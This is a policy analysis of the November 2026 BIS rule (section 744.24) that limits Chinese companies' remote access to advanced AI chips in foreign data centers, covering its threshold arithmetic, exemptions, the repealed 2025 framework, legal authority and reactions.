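In January 2024 BIS proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal was mainly a way to collect information, and it did not cover a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. The Biden administration left office a year later without finalizing it.

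The 2025 framework went further by restricting compute rentals for the largest training runs, though approved operators could still run finished models for Chinese companies. BIS abandoned these conditions with the rest of the framework.

On the same day in May 2025, BIS issued a policy statement on training models for Chinese companies. Supplying chips to a cloud provider for such training was now a red flag that the work might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A foreign company that trained a model with such uses could be added to the Entity List. The consequences depended on what the provider knew or had reason to know, Mondaq explains, so most commercial rentals were unaffected. If ByteDance told its provider that a model would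 write advertisements, the provider had little way to show otherwise.

Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access. He said China could "access our tech through the cloud" (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. BIS had urged Congress to pass it.

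### What section 744.24 requires

BIS published the rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect that day. In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The rule's text replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, as an executive order requires.

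The new section 744.24 of the export regulations applies to chips in entry 3A090, except separate high-bandwidth memory, and to the computers that contain them. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a foreign data center provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies that are headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is based there. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the data center does or will do so. No license exception applies, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

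The requirement also covers indirect access. If a Singaporean startup rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for Tencent, the data center is providing computing power "for" a Chinese company, even though the startup is not Chinese. According to Holland & Knight, the same applies if the customer takes part in such training or provides models to a Chinese company. This last case could cover a lot of ordinary business. An Australian developer might rent 5,000 chips and sell a Chinese bank a model that needs ten of them. BIS should state whether it would count 5,000 chips or ten.

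Several data centers count as one if they are "linked", which Morrison Foerster describes as networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough. Without this provision, an operator could have put 700 chips in each of ten buildings and run them as one cluster.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data center in Jakarta has served only Indonesian companies and then rents 1,000 H100s to Alibaba, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. The owner or operator needs a license, even if another company imported the chips. Suppliers who ship chips without a license must warn the recipient of this requirement in advance, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The usual allowance for foreign products with a small share of American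 content does not apply, so a buyer cannot avoid the requirement by building the chips into a foreign-made system.

Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way on November 19 can go ahead under the old rules if they arrive within about a month.

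BIS reviews large rentals case by case, so it may still allow them. Oddly, ByteDance faces a presumption of denial if it wants to buy H200s for its own data center in Malaysia, but only case-by-case review if it wants to rent the same chips there from a Malaysian owner.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to choose which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempted computing power provided only for such "commercial recommender systems" because it does not consider them the same threat to national security, but the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the system must be designed and used only to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and a system that also generates text, images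 or software does not qualify.

ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary of the exemption, since TikTok depends on recommending videos. But it also develops language models, which can use the same chips. An operator that rents 10,000 chips to ByteDance for recommendations would have to make sure that nobody uses them to train language models. It could limit the software that runs on the machines, but customers who rent whole servers usually install their own. The exemption is reasonable in principle, though for a company like ByteDance it depends on the customer's honesty.

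### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

The threshold converts into chips and training time as follows:

1. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96. A data center can therefore rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold, and the 758th crosses it.
2. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12,000,000 TPP is 12,000,000 / 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17.
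3. At 40% utilization, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second.
4. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 10^26 / (3 × 10^17) = 3.3 × 10^8 seconds, or about 10.6 years.

The number is smaller for newer chips. National Law Review calculates that exceeding the threshold takes 334 Nvidia B200s, or five GB200 racks with 72 chips each.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and notes that the 2025 framework let a buyer import more than twice as much each year without a license. That comparison is a little unfair, because the 2025 allowance was for buyers BIS was not worried about, while the new threshold counts only what Chinese and other restricted companies use. A data center with a million chips and no such customers is unaffected. A better comparison is the May 2025 guidance, which told exporters to look more closely at data centers above 10 MW. 758 H100s draw only about 1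 MW.

Nobody would train a frontier model for ten years, so the threshold is far too low if BIS only wants to stop training runs of 10^26 operations. The threshold makes more sense if BIS wants to stop anyone from training models as capable as the ones it worried about in January 2025. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, 757 H100s could train such a model in about three and a half months by January 2027. At Egan's slower rate, they would need about 16 months. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train V3, the model on which it based R1. That training would take 757 chips of the same speed five months.

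The threshold also covers running models. A Chinese company that serves an app to Indonesian users from 1,000 H100s in Jakarta is above the threshold even if it trains nothing there.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once but not how long the customer can rent them. A Chinese university that rents 800 H100s for a weekend exceeds the limit, although it performs only about 5.5 × 10^22 operations. A company can rent 700 for a year without exceeding it and perform about 8.7 × 10^24, or 160 times as many. A limit on chip-hours per customer would fit the risk of training better, and cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing.

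### Splitting a rental

A second test applies alongside the threshold. The headquarters test from 2023 requires a license to export advanced chips "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS now reads those words to include a company that rents more than half of a data center's computing power, whatever the size of the data center. The two tests give these results:

| Arrangement | H100s rented to Chinese companies | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half the data center? | License? |
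|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company rents in a 10,000-chip data center | 800 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ten affiliates of one company rent 100 each there | 1,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One company rents 500 in each of two linked 5,000-chip data centers | 1,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| One company rents 700 in each of ten unlinked 5,000-chip data centers | 7,000 | No | No | No |
| One company rents in a 1,000-chip data center | 600 | No | Yes | Yes, on BIS's reading |

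Splitting a rental among affiliates doesn't avoid the threshold if the operator identifies their common parent. It is less clear whether rentals by unrelated Chinese companies are added together, for example when ten of them rent 100 chips each. The summary by BIS suggests they are, because it refers to computing power supplied to "companies" headquartered in the restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to a single company, and on that reading one building could serve any number of unrelated Chinese companies with 757 chips each. BIS could clarify this in the final rule.

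Splitting the work among unlinked providers does work, because each data center counts only its own chips. Training one large model this way would be hard, since chips in different buildings exchange results slowly. If the customer connected the sites with its own software, they might count as linked data centers, but each operator could be unaware of the others.

Running a finished model is much easier to split, because the customer can put a copy in each data center and send each user to whichever one is free. A Chinese company could therefore serve an app from 7,000 H100s in ten places without a license. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the research firm's work, reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training back to China and run their models abroad. The way BIS counts chips would encourage that. The rule expressly allows BIS to respond with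 is-informed letters to individual companies, but BIS would first have to notice the pattern.

The rule does not cover data centers in the United States. National Law Review points out that section 744.24 applies to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and a chip in Texas has undergone none of these. An American company therefore needs a license to rent 800 H100s to ByteDance if the chips are in Johor, but not if they are in Dallas. US authorities can inspect a site in Dallas more easily, but the customer gets the same computing power. The 2024 proposal would have covered American providers, so a version of it would complement the new rule.

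### Five countries that need licenses for every chip

The rule also requires a license to send any 3A090 chip, or a computer that contains one, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer it within those countries. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS reviews applications case by case and considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig. That gives Malaysia's government a reason to carry out its plan to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use.

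Buyers headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, don't need this license. Their suppliers must instead send BIS a monthly report that lists every party to the transaction and its parent, the final destination and users, and each product's name, TPP, quantity and shipping date. The reports also cover servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia, which don't appear in US export filings. BIS could use the reports to build a fairly complete list of the chips American companies have in these five countries.

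For three buyers in Malaysia, the rules have changed like this:

| Buyer | 2025 framework as written | May 2025 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University that wants 16 H100s | Small-order exception | Requirement not enforced | License |
| Local cloud company that wants 5,000 | License, with approval presumed up to the national total | Requirement not enforced | License, reviewed case by case |
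| American cloud company that wants 5,000 | License or approved status | Requirement not enforced | No license, monthly reports |

The Malaysian university is worse off than it would have been under the framework that the administration called too bureaucratic. Sixteen chips are too few for large-scale smuggling, and BIS could have avoided many applications by keeping an exception for small orders of, say, 50 chips a year. The local cloud company no longer faces a national cap but has lost the presumption of approval. American cloud companies gain the most because they are also free of the 2025 location ratios. They can expand in Malaysia as fast as they like while local competitors wait for licenses.

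This advantage depends on where the buyer is headquartered, which smugglers can choose. Hao Global, the dormant company that smuggled chips, was based in Texas. A similar company could order servers for Malaysia without a license, though BIS would see its name in the monthly report. Section 744.24 still applies to an American owner that rents too much capacity to Chinese companies.

Two law firms describe the rule's treatment of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) differently. Holland & Knight lists a license requirement for the UAE among the rule's changes, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Greenberg Traurig writes that the UAE keeps its separate treatment under the July 2026 rule. The two accounts are consistent if BIS has restated the July arrangement, which required licenses for companies other than listed buyers. BIS's summary names only the other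 five countries as new.

### What BIS repealed and what it kept

The repeal ended an awkward period in which the GAO considered the 2025 framework legally in effect while BIS ignored it. BIS removed:

- **The worldwide license requirement**, along with the country tiers and allocations. A license requirement based on destination remains for the countries listed since 2023, with the five additions and the separate treatment of the UAE.
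- **The control on model weights**, entry 4E091, and the foreign direct product rule that extended it to models trained abroad.
- **The license exceptions** for close partners and for small orders.
- **The approval program for data centers**, including universal and national status.

BIS kept the license exception for the chip supply chain and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips. Without that scope, Section 744.24 would not cover a Taiwanese-made chip in a Malaysian-owned data center. The Trump administration's rule therefore depends on a part of the Biden framework that attracted far less criticism than the tiers.

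BIS could have kept more of the framework. It repealed the approval program just as it began asking data centers abroad to screen their customers, keep records and prove who owns them. The framework listed conditions for these practices and had an outside assessor check the security conditions. An operator in Thailand, for example, now has to convince each supplier separately that it has done enough, and it has no certificate to show them.

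### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. WilmerHale doubts this, because the 2018 export control act covers goods, software and technology, and the rule appears to regulate a service that one foreign company provides to another. BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that the agency once thought it needed a new law.

BIS has a good answer for new shipments, because export controls have long restricted hardware based on its intended use. A supplier may need a license for an ordinary pump if it knows the buyer will use it in a missile program, and nobody would say that this requirement regulates missile programs abroad. Requiring a license for a chip because of what the data center will do with it is similar.

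The argument is weaker for installed chips that an operator starts renting to Chinese companies, but it still works because the regulations count a change of use as a transfer within a country. It fails for a data center that has served Alibaba since 2024 and continues to do so. Neither the location nor the use of its chips has changed, so there is no transfer to license. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day license would lift. In practice, the threat of future export restrictions may be enough to make operators comply, because a data center that cannot buy new chips will soon lose its customers.

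BIS's position is weakest when applied to past sales. Holland & Knight quotes the agency as now maintaining that the 2023 headquarters test "is not, and has never been limited" to companies that receive or operate the chips. Under that reading, a supplier that sold chips in 2024 to a Malaysian data center used mainly by ByteDance would have broken the law, and BIS wants such companies to report themselves.

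Documents from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) make this hard to accept. The published text gives the example of a "PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located abroad, which is a Chinese company that runs the servers. When BIS issued that rule in 2023, it asked cloud providers how they might identify customers who were developing powerful models, an odd question if renting to such customers was already illegal. As late as May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) described the requirement as applying to exports "to entities" headquartered in these countries and did not mention renting. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier projects "significant but contestable".

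A company in this position must either admit a violation it may not have committed or risk prosecution if prosecutors agree with BIS. A court ruling would help, but the 2018 act exempts BIS's actions from much of the usual judicial review of agencies, so a company may have to risk a penalty to get a ruling. Congress could settle the question for future rentals by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

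### Finding the ultimate parent

The rule works only if data centers know who their customers are. A chip supplier must obtain information about the data center's customer checks, including whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center refuses or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. Suppliers must also keep records of these checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

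The largest Chinese developers are easy to identify. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have well-known headquarters, and a cloud company that rents 5,000 chips to one of them can't plausibly claim not to know where it is based. These companies probably account for much of the demand, so the rule can have a large effect even if operators check only their customers' names.

Smaller or newer customers are harder to check. Two governments have investigated Megaspeed, yet people still disagree about who was behind it. A data center in Thailand with a small legal team is unlikely to do better with an unknown startup in Singapore. A customer's real owner may be hiding behind nominees, and the customer may refuse to name its own clients because its contracts require confidentiality.

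The required checks are also broader than the license requirement, because they cover any ownership or control by people in the restricted countries, while the need for a license depends on where the company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A French startup with a Chinese investor who owns 5% is not a Chinese company under that definition, but a cautious supplier might still turn it away because refusing a customer is easier than arguing with BIS. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the license requirement itself as covering companies that people in these countries own or control, so lawyers already disagree about how far it extends. BIS could prevent some unnecessary refusals by publishing an ownership percentage below which suppliers need not worry.

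### Reactions so far

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and breaking understandings between the two countries. It promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The rule came out the week Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen.

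The rule also came days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy prompted the rule. It may have affected the timing, but officials had been working on a rule about rented computing since at least August.

Nvidia had already told data center operators earlier in November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That requirement closely matches BIS's reading of the 2023 test but does little to keep operators under the new threshold. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and meet Nvidia's requirement, but those chips would total about 65 times the threshold of 12 million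 TPP.

By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is enough to rent about 240,000 H100s for three years. Some of the delayed contracts may resume if BIS grants licenses.

Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the rule raises the cost of advanced computing in China and will slow down AI companies there. Li also expects Chinese chipmakers to benefit because they now have the domestic market to themselves. Triolo told Pak that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic factories have not kept up with demand, though that could start to change in 2027. BIS is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, four weeks before existing data centers need their licenses.
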